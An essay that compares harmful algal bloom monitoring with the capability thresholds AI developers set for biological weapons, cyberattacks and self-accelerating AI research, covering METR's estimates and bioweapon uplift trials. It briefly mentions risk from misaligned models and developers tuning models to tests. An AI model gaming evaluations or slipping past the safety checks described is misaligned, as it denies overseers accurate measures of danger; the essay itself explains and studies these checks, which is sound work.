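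A 2023 guide from FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, and two partner organisations recommends at least two to three days' warning of a harmful bloom. Weekly counts can't give that warning if the cells and the toxin both arrive between visits. Dees (2021), in *Improving the predictability of harmful algal blooms around the Shetland Islands*, used a computer model of currents to show that *Dinophysis* can drift to Shetland from as far as the edge of the European continental shelf. He advises farmers to take more care after long spells of westerly wind, which they can observe without waiting for a count.

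Cell counts are still useful despite the bad week in Shetland. Holtrop and colleagues examined Scottish records from 2001 to 2015, including cases in which mussels went from no detected toxin to an unsafe level within a week. When cell counts were available for these cases, they would almost always have signalled a possible problem.

Counts can also mislead at the end of a bloom. Mussels retain *Dinophysis* toxins for a long time, so they can still be unsafe after the cells have almost disappeared from the water. A farmer who resumed harvesting as soon as the count fell below 100 could sell poisonous mussels.

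### Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

AI developers also set thresholds one hazard at a time, but they define them by what someone could do with a model's help. The three largest American developers all have thresholds for biological weapons, each set at a different level.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns "non-novel" weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them.

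The higher threshold concerns new weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main obstacle to developing them. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The model would have to replace the specialist such a team would otherwise need to recruit, one of perhaps a few hundred leading experts.

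These thresholds require different evidence. One model might explain established methods clearly enough to help a beginner but not help a specialist working on an unsolved problem. Another might help only people who already know a great deal.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, also separates beginners from experts. A model reaches the High threshold if it gives someone with a basic relevant background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what that person could have done using the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention.

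OpenAI's High threshold looks close to Anthropic's lower one, but the wording differs. OpenAI asks whether the person could create a threat, while Anthropic also asks whether they could deploy it and whether the damage could be catastrophic. A model that helped a beginner make a known agent but gave no useful help in releasing it could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to increase the expected severe harm. To apply the threshold, the company has to judge how much the model helps these people, how many of them might try to cause such harm, and how much damage they would do.

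The thresholds also use different baselines for what people could do without the model. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's higher threshold gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model that added slightly to what was possible in 2023 would look like a larger gain against 2021. A fixed year helps show cumulative progress, since a baseline that moved forward with each new model could make every step look small.

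### Thresholds for cyberattacks

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity if it can automate either a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. The Critical threshold is much higher. A model could reach it, for example, by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems without human help.

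A model would reach Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold if it helped with high-impact attacks enough to increase the expected severe harm. The two companies could agree about what a model can do and still reach different answers about whether it meets their thresholds. Defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws, which might reduce the expected harm, but the model would still have automated the work.

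Anthropic was more tentative about cyber operations. Version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, listed them as an ability to investigate but set no formal threshold that would require stronger safeguards.

With separate thresholds, a developer can respond when a system is more capable in one field than another. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can use a computer to carry out tasks. It applied the safeguards for High capability in biology but judged that the system had not reached High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a beginner cause severe biological harm, and was acting as a precaution. Scottish staff take a similar precaution when they test mussels because they have found *Alexandrium*, which may turn out to be harmless. However, extra safeguards on a widely used AI system affect many more people than an extra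 mussel test.

### From test scores to a decision

In biology, dangerous-capability evaluations include written questions, problems about failed laboratory work, and longer assignments that specialists mark. In cybersecurity, examiners may have a model look for flaws they planted in a program, or try to move through a simulated company network. Specialists also question models directly, because a fixed set of questions can miss abilities that a persistent user would find.

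A test score is like a cell count, while a capability threshold is closer to a statement that the mussels are unsafe. Scottish scientists could relate cell counts to unsafe mussels because they had thousands of water samples and thousands of toxin measurements from the same coast. AI developers have no comparable record of models' scores and the attacks that followed, and nobody would want the attacks needed to build one. They have to choose pass marks using expert judgement and smaller experiments.

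Google DeepMind has partly dealt with this problem by setting alert thresholds on its tests, which it tries to make low enough that a model will trip the alert before it becomes dangerous. Scotland's limit of 40 *Alexandrium* cells per litre has the same purpose. The approach works only if the company tests often enough. In the first version of its framework, published in May 2024, the company aimed to test again whenever effective computation (training compute adjusted for better methods) had grown sixfold, and after every three months of further training. If an ability grew from negligible to dangerous within one of those intervals, the alert would come too late, as the weekly count did in Shetland.

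### The species nobody counted

A count of one species does not measure the others. In August 2019 *Karenia mikimotoi*, a relative of the Florida alga that kills fish, passed 2.5 million cells per litre at Arisaig on Scotland's west coast. Davidson and colleagues show that the official traffic-light guidance for shellfish was still green. The green rating was correct, since *Karenia mikimotoi* does not make shellfish poisonous to people, but it would have badly misled a salmon farmer who relied on it.

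It is more worrying when nobody is counting the species responsible for the hazard. *Dinophysis Toxins* notes that the authorities recognised the risk of poisoning from *Dinophysis* only after people had fallen ill or regulation of its toxins had begun. Even then, the list of species to watch can grow. *Review of DSP Toxicity in Ireland* reports that two species of *Dinophysis* had been the main causes of toxicity there, but a third, *Dinophysis tripos*, was also involved in a toxic event in 2014.

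*Azadinium* is a clearer case, because Scottish scientists knew that it was toxic but couldn't count it routinely. Between 2011 and 2013, 44 shellfish samples exceeded the legal limit for the toxins it produces, one of them by almost four times. Laboratories found this by testing the shellfish directly for the toxins, and a programme that relied only on cell counts would have missed all 44 samples.

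One remedy is to keep reviewing hazards that have no threshold yet. The UK Committee on Toxicity's *Statement of advice on the risk to human health* ranked emerging marine toxins by scoring how poisonous they are, how often they occur, whether people have fallen ill and what monitoring exists. OpenAI keeps a comparable list of "research categories", which are areas that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet its conditions for a formal threshold. In April 2025 that list included nuclear and radiological weapons, which a Google DeepMind threshold already covered.

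Developers have also disagreed about whether to set thresholds for persuasion. OpenAI's original framework had thresholds for a model's ability to change people's beliefs, but the company removed them in April 2025 and said it would deal with the risk through other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model that became much more persuasive that autumn could have crossed a threshold at Google DeepMind, but OpenAI no longer had one for persuasion.

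A field named in a threshold may still go untested. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for models that could greatly accelerate research in areas where rapid progress might threaten international security, and it gives energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples. For now the company tests models only on AI research, partly because it considers that field "more tractable to assess". It also argues that AI research is the most important field to watch because faster progress there could quickly bring on the other threats. But these tests could miss a model that was unusually good at weapons development and ordinary at AI research.

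## Departure from normal growth: bloom anomalies and faster AI progress

A reading of 8 micrograms of chlorophyll per litre would be ordinary in many lakes surrounded by farmland but extremely high in the open Mediterranean. Many oceanographers therefore define a bloom as a departure from the level or growth rate that is normal for that place, so they don't have to choose a species in advance or find a single cut-off that suits every sea. Similarly, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds for AI research depends on how much faster AI is improving than it used to. Both results depend heavily on what people count as normal.

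### Readings above the median

The simplest method uses several years of chlorophyll readings from one place. A researcher finds the median, the value that half the readings exceed, and adds a margin, often 5% but sometimes 15% or 20%. The bloom starts when chlorophyll rises above this threshold and ends when it falls below it.

Suppose the median is 1 microgram per litre and ten weekly readings are 0.80, 1.02, 1.07, 1.04, 1.09, 1.18, 1.30, 1.17, 1.08 and 0.90. A 5% margin gives two blooms, one of one week and one of five. A 15% margin gives one bloom of three weeks, and a 20% margin gives one of a single week. If chlorophyll had peaked at 1.19 instead of 1.30, the 20% margin would have given no bloom that year. Researchers can discard short blooms by requiring a minimum length, but then they have to choose the length.

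Kournopoulou, Kikaki and colleagues (2024), in *Atlas of phytoplankton phenology indices in selected Eastern Mediterranean marine ecosystems*, used a threshold method on 23 years of satellite data. In each of 20 areas they found a main growth period of between 154 and 210 days. A line near the median tends to produce periods of about this length, because half of all readings lie above the median by definition. The method will therefore find a long "bloom" almost anywhere, including in very clear water, as four Greek gulfs from the atlas show:

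| Gulf | Peak chlorophyll (micrograms per litre) | Growth period (days) | Status, based on average chlorophyll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amvrakikos | 7.8 | 189 | Bad |
| Thermaikos | 5.3 | 154 | Bad |
| Corinth | 0.7 | 210 | Good |
| Heraklion | 0.16 | 182 | High (the best grade) |

Chlorophyll peaks almost 50 times higher in Amvrakikos than in Heraklion, yet their growth periods differ by only a week. Among the coastal areas, polluted Thermaikos has the shortest growth period and the much cleaner Gulf of Corinth has the longest. The dates of the growth period are useful to fisheries scientists, because young fish and shrimps survive better if they hatch when there is food, but they are a weak indicator of whether the water is in good condition.

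However, a relative method can tolerate some kinds of instrument error. If a satellite always read 30% too high, its median would also be 30% too high, and the method would still give the same start date for the bloom. Kournopoulou and colleagues tested their satellite dates against water samples from two stations in the Saronikos Gulf, near Athens. The satellite start date was a week earlier than the sample date at one station and identical at the other.

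### Growth from day to day

Other methods use the speed of growth instead of the level. The net growth rate is the rate at which algae multiply minus the rate at which they die, sink or get eaten. Researchers can estimate it from two readings:

net growth rate = ln(later reading ÷ earlier reading) ÷ days between them

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If chlorophyll rises from 2 to 8 micrograms per litre in 14 days, the rate is about 0.1 per day, so the algae double every week. A bloom is a run of days on which the rate stays above zero. Requiring several days in a row prevents one noisy reading from counting as a bloom.

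In 2021 the lake ecologists Peter Isles and Francesco Pomati proposed an operational framework for defining and forecasting blooms. The growth rate is useful to a forecaster because it turns positive while algae are still scarce, perhaps weeks before anyone sees green water. It is less useful to a swimmer, because it is zero on the day a bloom peaks and negative for days afterwards, even if scum still covers the lake.

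A rising reading at one place doesn't always mean algae are growing there. In the Shetland bloom of July 2013, the wind carried *Dinophysis* in from offshore. An instrument on the coast would have recorded a rapid increase even if the cells had stopped dividing. A manager worried about shellfish would still want the warning, but a scientist studying what makes algae multiply would have to leave that week out.

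### Unusual for the season

Many waters have a bloom every spring. To find only the blooms that the season does not explain, researchers can subtract the typical reading for each week of the year from the actual reading. A common statistical rule then takes the range that holds the middle half of the remainders and flags any remainder that lies above this range by more than one and a half times its width.

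For example, an estuary might typically have 7 micrograms of chlorophyll per litre in mid-April and 2 in mid-August, with the middle half of the remainders between −0.5 and +0.5. That range is 1 microgram wide, so the rule flags any reading more than 2 micrograms above the typical value. A reading of 8 would count as a bloom in August, when it is 6 above typical, but not in April, when it is only 1 above.

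A regular spring bloom rarely counts as a bloom under a seasonal baseline, like the one in the Danish estuary study, yet it is the event that researchers using the median usually want to date. With the same ten years of data, one scientist could therefore report a bloom every year and another could report none, and both would have applied their definitions correctly.

### Two lakes with opposite results

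Suppose Lake A normally has 2 micrograms of chlorophyll per litre and rises to 8 one summer, while Lake B stays between 38 and 42 all year. A fixed cut-off of 10 flags only Lake B. A cut-off 20% above each lake's median would be 2.4 for Lake A and 48 for Lake B, so it flags only Lake A.

Both results are useful. Chlorophyll in Lake A has quadrupled, perhaps because a farm has spilled fertiliser or a new species has arrived. It would be worth taking a sample, even though 8 is within the European target for a moderately deep lake. In Lake B, dense algae can use up oxygen and shade out plants however long they have been there. A warning system based only on departures would not flag Lake B, because its algae have always been dense.

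### A baseline that moves

Managers also have to decide whether to update the baseline. Suppose a lake's median chlorophyll starts at 5 micrograms per litre and rises by 15% every year. If officials raise an alarm only when the median is more than 20% above the previous year's, they will never raise one, even though the median will be about 20 after ten years, four times where it started. If they had kept the original baseline, they would have raised the alarm in the second year, when the median passed 6.

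A fixed baseline can also go out of date when normal levels fall. In the Thermaikos Gulf, off the Greek city of Thessaloniki, chlorophyll readings peaked at 8.34 micrograms per litre in 1997–2000 but at only 4.52 over the next 15 years. Kournopoulou and colleagues cite research linking the fall to lower river flow and better sewage treatment. A new peak of 7 would look unremarkable against the older readings, though it would be far above what is typical of the cleaner gulf.

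### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

New AI models usually outperform older ones, so a rule that flagged any model above the historical average would flag nearly every release. Anthropic instead looks at how fast models are improving. The concern is that AI could speed up AI research, which would produce better AI that could speed up the research further.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the company can reach its threshold for automated research in either of two ways. One is for its models to become able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires both of the following:

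- Anthropic must "observe or expect" overall AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate.
- It must be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, and that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration.

Only the full-replacement condition is about what a model can do. A company could meet the acceleration condition while people still made all the important research decisions, if AI helped them enough.

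Anthropic compares the current rate of progress with two baselines: the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Progress has to be twice as fast as both, so the threshold is twice the higher baseline. If the company expected a gain of 12 points a year on a capability index, but its best earlier run had averaged 15, the threshold would be 30 points a year.

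This wording guards against the moving-baseline problem. If AI made progress 40% faster each year than the year before, a company that compared each year only with the previous one would never see a doubling. Compared with the original rate, though, progress would be almost twice as fast after two years and 2.7 times as fast after three. Someone still has to decide when AI's help became significant, and therefore which years belong in the baseline.

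### What it takes to double progress

In Anthropic's example, a developer in a normal year might use three times as much computing power and make its methods three times as efficient, which together are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years' progress in one, so the increase would be 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. On an index where each ninefold increase added 15 points, an 81-fold increase would add 30.

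If computing power still tripled, better methods would have to supply the other 27-fold improvement, which is three normal years' worth (3 × 3 × 3). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that methods would have to improve roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast as normal, and widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the total speed-up and AI's share of it.

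Researchers would have to speed up by even more, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, uses a simple economic model in which labour and experiments matter equally. If computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster, the pace of improvement in methods rises only with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling that pace would require four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because researchers would also use up the easier discoveries sooner.

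Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But people voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. A worker who feels 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish, so research may not progress 12 times faster. Anthropic's policy likewise says that doubling research productivity does not necessarily double progress.

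### From "below two" to "about two"

Anthropic's risk reports explain how dangerous the company thinks its models are. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its size and wording. METR also thought the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely.

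Anthropic's August report acknowledged that research was speeding up. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". On the acceleration threshold, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe that the work was moving twice as fast.

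Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private figures, calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

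The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much too small to measure reliably. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning.

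### METR's estimate of the acceleration

On the same day, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff had spent 11 weeks examining internal data and had conducted about 15 interviews. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

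For the part of the evidence that METR could publish, it used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

| Calculation | Recent rate ÷ earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
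| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty about choices in the analysis, such as which models to include and what to assume about how difficulty varies between tasks. Brinsa reports that different assumptions about difficulty produced results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A result of 1.1 would mean that progress had barely accelerated, while 2.9 would be well past Anthropic's threshold.

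METR offered two possible explanations for the lower result with all developers' models. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their ability, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Alternatively, Anthropic may have tuned its models to tests less than other developers did, in which case the figure of 1.4 could be too low.

METR also had to determine whether the rate had changed or one unusually good model had caused a single jump. A lake scientist who gets one high reading has the same problem and waits to see whether growth continues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who saw only released models could attribute the change to a single jump at Claude Mythos. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made a lasting change look more likely.

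Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR and Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to interpret the redacted evidence. News coverage conveyed little of that doubt. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as development moving "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier.

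### Observing and expecting

Accounts differ on what Anthropic then told investors. Cotra, writing on November 6, quotes a securities filing in which the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner writes that Anthropic said it had already met the threshold.

The gap between these statements is smaller than it looks because of the policy's wording. The acceleration condition applies if Anthropic observes *or expects* a doubling, so a company that expects to reach twice the normal rate soon has arguably already met that part of the condition. A lake manager who expects a bloom next week, by contrast, would normally issue a forecast and wait for the readings before declaring a bloom.

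Cotra interprets METR's findings to mean that, on the overall trend, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic concluded otherwise in a technical report, but that report covered only its newest released model.

### Whether AI caused the change

A water manager can declare a bloom without knowing what caused it, but to apply its acceleration condition, Anthropic also has to consider whether automation is responsible for faster AI progress.

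*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic counted only AI's share of the 0.9 increase, the figure would fall from 1.9 to about 1.7. The policy doesn't require this subtraction, because AI only has to be a plausible and substantial cause.

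Another possible explanation concerns the baseline. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the group's index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as over the previous two years. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a growing emphasis on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers.

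The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that this earlier acceleration came mainly from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no similar change until late 2025. On this view, each company sped up about twofold once, and Anthropic may have benefited from reinforcement learning later. If so, METR could be right about the doubling but give AI assistance too much credit for it.

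This argument also helps explain why the frontier as a whole hasn't become four times as fast. The doublings happened at different companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and at different times, so multiplying them would be wrong. However, the argument doesn't rule out a large role for AI in Anthropic's recent progress. METR saw evidence on the causes that was redacted, so outside critics could not consider it.

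### A different metric shows a sevenfold change

Later in November, OpenAI published a different measure of progress, pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers often convert it into perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. A model with a perplexity of 4 is about as uncertain as someone guessing among four equally likely words, so lower is better.

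OpenAI measured the perplexity of 13 models on a fixed sample from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results, with a break in February 2026. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year before the break and about 14% a year after it.

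Progress would be far beyond a doubling on that figure alone, but the baseline was unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models became much more capable during that time, mostly because of training after pretraining.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Someone tracking only loss would have seen almost no progress between the two models, despite the large jump in capability. Loss therefore missed much of the acceleration of 2024, though it later showed a dramatic acceleration in 2026.

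In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation for the sevenfold figure. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied all the research accumulated in that time at once. A slow baseline can inflate such a ratio. If loss had been falling by 0.044 a year before the break instead of 0.022, the same recent progress would count as a 3.5-fold acceleration. Similarly, Lake A's fourfold rise was striking partly because the lake had so little algae to begin with.

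Measurement problems may also have affected the result. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve could be an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI's sample was small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o the company changed how it divides text into fragments, which can alter the score.

METR has since offered another hypothesis for why loss and capability scores diverge. It proposed in December that models differ in how well they use extra text when working through a problem, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). This could explain why OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend while capability indices did not.

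Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but warns that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Anthropic's threshold refers to overall capabilities, so loss could support a finding of acceleration but could not establish it alone.

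### OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement

OpenAI also compares AI research with an earlier baseline, but its thresholds are quite different. The April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets the High threshold at a model whose effect, relative to 2024, is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

The Critical threshold requires fully automated AI research. OpenAI accepts either of two signs of this: an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, or a model that brings about a generation of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. The company would have to sustain that speed for several months.

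OpenAI calls the agent a leading indicator and the faster progress a lagging one. The progress must be sustained for several months, much like the rule that a bloom needs a run of days with positive growth. This requirement reduces the risk of a false alarm from one lucky result, but anyone who waited for the lagging indicator would learn of the danger months after it began. Anthropic can avoid that delay by acting on an expected doubling, though its decision then depends on a forecast.

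The fivefold rate is a far higher threshold than Anthropic's doubling. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a 9-fold increase, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold increase in a year (9²), while the fivefold rate would mean about a 59,000-fold increase (9⁵).

OpenAI's High threshold is probably much easier to reach. If every assistant did as much useful work as the researcher it helped, labour would double. In the model Cotra uses, methods would then improve about 1.4 times as fast. If computing power kept growing at its usual rate, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast. This rough calculation implies that a company progressing at twice the normal rate could be well past OpenAI's High threshold, at Anthropic's, and still far from OpenAI's Critical one.

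## Measures of harm: toxin concentration and trials with human participants

Some authorities test lake water for algal toxins, because chlorophyll, cell counts and growth rates can show that a lake has a lot of algae, or a harmful kind, but not how much toxin is in the water. The closest equivalent for AI is an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Both tests measure something closer to the harm than the other metrics do, but they are slow and can miss a danger that nobody thought to test for.

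### Why some authorities test for the toxin

Some strains of *Microcystis* have the genes for making microcystins and others don't. The two look the same under a microscope, and one bloom can contain both. The World Health Organization's *Cyanobacterial toxins* (2020), the background document for the organization's current limits, explains that toxin levels fluctuate widely because blooms are patchy, strains are mixed, and the amount each strain produces varies. A genetic test can detect some of the genes for making microcystins, but it can't show whether the cells have made any toxin.

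A water treatment plant can filter out most algal cells, along with the toxin inside them. But dying cells release toxin into the water, and some treatment chemicals burst intact cells. The plant then needs another treatment, such as activated carbon or ozone, to remove the dissolved toxin. A chlorophyll reading of the tap water could be close to zero even if this treatment failed.

Laboratories commonly measure microcystins with test kits that contain antibodies that bind to them. A kit gives one figure for the whole group, which has more than 200 known variants. A more precise method separates the variants and identifies them by mass, but the laboratory needs a reference sample of each variant, and suppliers don't sell them all.

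### The limits for microcystins

WHO and the EPA publish different limits, shown here in micrograms per litre:

| Use of the water | WHO | EPA |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking, over a lifetime | 1 | None |
| Drinking, short term, adults | 12 | 1.6 |
| Drinking, short term, infants and small children | 3 | 0.3 |
| Swimming and other recreation | 24 | 8 |

WHO's short-term limits apply for about two weeks, while a plant improves its treatment. The drinking-water limits listed by the EPA (2025) apply for ten days, and the adult limit also covers school-age children. The American limit for recreation comes from a Federal Register notice (2019).

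Toxicologists derive these limits from experiments on rodents, because studies of people who fell ill rarely recorded how much toxin they had swallowed. The basic formula is:

limit = (harmless dose × body weight) ÷ (safety factor × litres swallowed per day)

WHO bases its limit for microcystin in recreational water on a study in which mice received the toxin every day for 13 weeks. The researchers saw no effects at a daily dose of 40 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. WHO divides this dose by a safety factor of 100: 10 in case people are more sensitive than mice, and another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. That leaves 0.4 micrograms per kilogram a day, or 6 micrograms for a child who weighs 15 kilograms. WHO assumes that the child swallows a quarter of a litre of water while playing in a lake, so the limit is 24 micrograms per litre.

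The drinking-water limits assume a 60-kilogram adult who drinks two litres a day, which gives a short-term limit of 12 micrograms per litre. For lifetime exposure, WHO allows only 80% of the acceptable dose to come from water, since food and other sources may supply some. It divides by a further 10 because the mouse study was short and the other evidence has gaps. The result is 0.96 micrograms per litre, which WHO rounds to 1.

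### Why WHO and the EPA disagree

The EPA started from a different experiment, in which rats drank water containing microcystin, as the environmental group WKFL (2019) pointed out in comments to regulators. That study lasted 28 days, and even its lowest dose, 50 micrograms per kilogram, damaged the rats' livers. WHO preferred the mouse study because it was longer, tested more doses and found one that did no harm. There is also evidence that liver cells die by a different mechanism in rats than in mice and humans. But the rats drank the toxin, as people would, whereas the mice received it all at once through a tube.

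The choice of animal matters less than the safety factor, since the doses from the animal studies are close, at 40 and 50 micrograms per kilogram a day. The EPA divided the rat dose of 50 by 1,000, partly because the rat study had found no harmless dose. Its acceptable daily dose is therefore 0.05 micrograms per kilogram, an eighth of WHO's short-term figure.

The EPA's recreational limit is nevertheless a third of WHO's, rather than an eighth, because the two agencies assume different body weights and water intakes for a child. The EPA assumes a child who weighs about 32 kilograms and swallows about 0.21 litres of water. WHO assumes a child who weighs less than half as much and swallows slightly more, and so takes in about 2.5 times as much water per kilogram of body weight.

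A lake with 15 micrograms per litre would therefore exceed the American limit but not the WHO's. Anyone with the reading can apply either limit, as with the different chlorophyll cut-offs.

### Toledo, August 2014

On 2 August 2014, Toledo told about 400,000 people not to drink or boil their tap water, because tests of the treated water had found more than 1 microgram of microcystins per litre. Boiling concentrates these toxins. The presence of algae alone would not have justified the warning, since Lake Erie, which supplies the city, has blooms most summers. The city lifted the warning on 4 August, after further tests.

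The threshold was WHO's lifetime limit, which Ohio used because the EPA had not yet published its own. If the same thing happened today and the treated water contained 2 micrograms per litre, the concentration would exceed both of the EPA's drinking-water limits, and the city would probably issue another warning. But it would be below WHO's short-term limits, even the one for infants, so under WHO's guidance the city could keep supplying the water for about two weeks while it fixed the problem. Officials still have to decide which limit suits the situation, even when the toxin reading is accurate.

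### What a toxin test can miss

Unlike a chlorophyll probe, a toxin test requires someone to collect water, take it to a laboratory and break open the cells before measuring the toxin. Results may take a day or more, by which time a scum may have moved. WHO acknowledges that catching the worst conditions in recreational waters would require daily instead of weekly sampling, which authorities usually can't manage. It recommends telling bathers to avoid heavy scums and water so green that they can barely see their feet when knee-deep.

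A toxin test also gives less warning than a rising cell count can, because it turns positive only once the toxin is present. *New tools and recommendations for a better management of harmful algal blooms* describes beach closures and seafood bans as reactive measures for this reason.

Laboratories can also miss toxins they don't test for. The EPA's drinking-water advisories cover two kinds of cyanobacterial toxin, microcystins and cylindrospermopsin. The agency also reviewed the evidence on anatoxin-a, which attacks the nervous system, but the advisories give no limit for it.

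WHO's *World Health Organization Information on Impacts from Blue Green Algae* (2020) describes a 1997 study in which bathers' illnesses were related to the number of cyanobacterial cells in the water but not to the concentration of microcystins, the best-known cyanobacterial toxins. Unidentified toxins, or bacteria living among the algae, may have been responsible. The Scottish Government's *Cyanobacteria (Blue-Green Algae) in Inland and Inshore Waters* (2012) reproduces WHO advice that authorities should monitor cyanobacteria themselves, because it was unclear whether scientists had identified all the important toxins.

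### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI model, because people who choose to use one might already be more skilled or determined. The group without the model can normally use the internet, as an attacker could. Researchers often use versions of the model without its usual safeguards, to find out what the model could do if someone bypassed them.

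Uplift is the difference the model makes to people's success rate, which can't be measured by testing the model alone. If 20% of people succeed without the model and 30% succeed with it, the uplift is 1.5-fold, or 10 percentage points.

### Trials of planning

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a trial in which participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Experts at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. All the participants made critical errors, but those using Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, scored 63% on average, against 25% for those with only the internet. This uplift of 2.53 was just below the threshold of 2.8 that Anthropic had set for stronger safeguards.

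The 63% had a margin of 13 points either way. Dividing both ends of that range by 25 gives an uplift of 2.0 to 3.0, so the true figure could have been on either side of the threshold. Anthropic adopted the stronger safeguards anyway, explaining that, given the model's improved results, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training.

Anthropic's technical report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a harder task, given in 2026 to biologists who had PhDs but no background in weapons. They had up to 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a virus, and nobody succeeded. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the work. Participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, and those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable.

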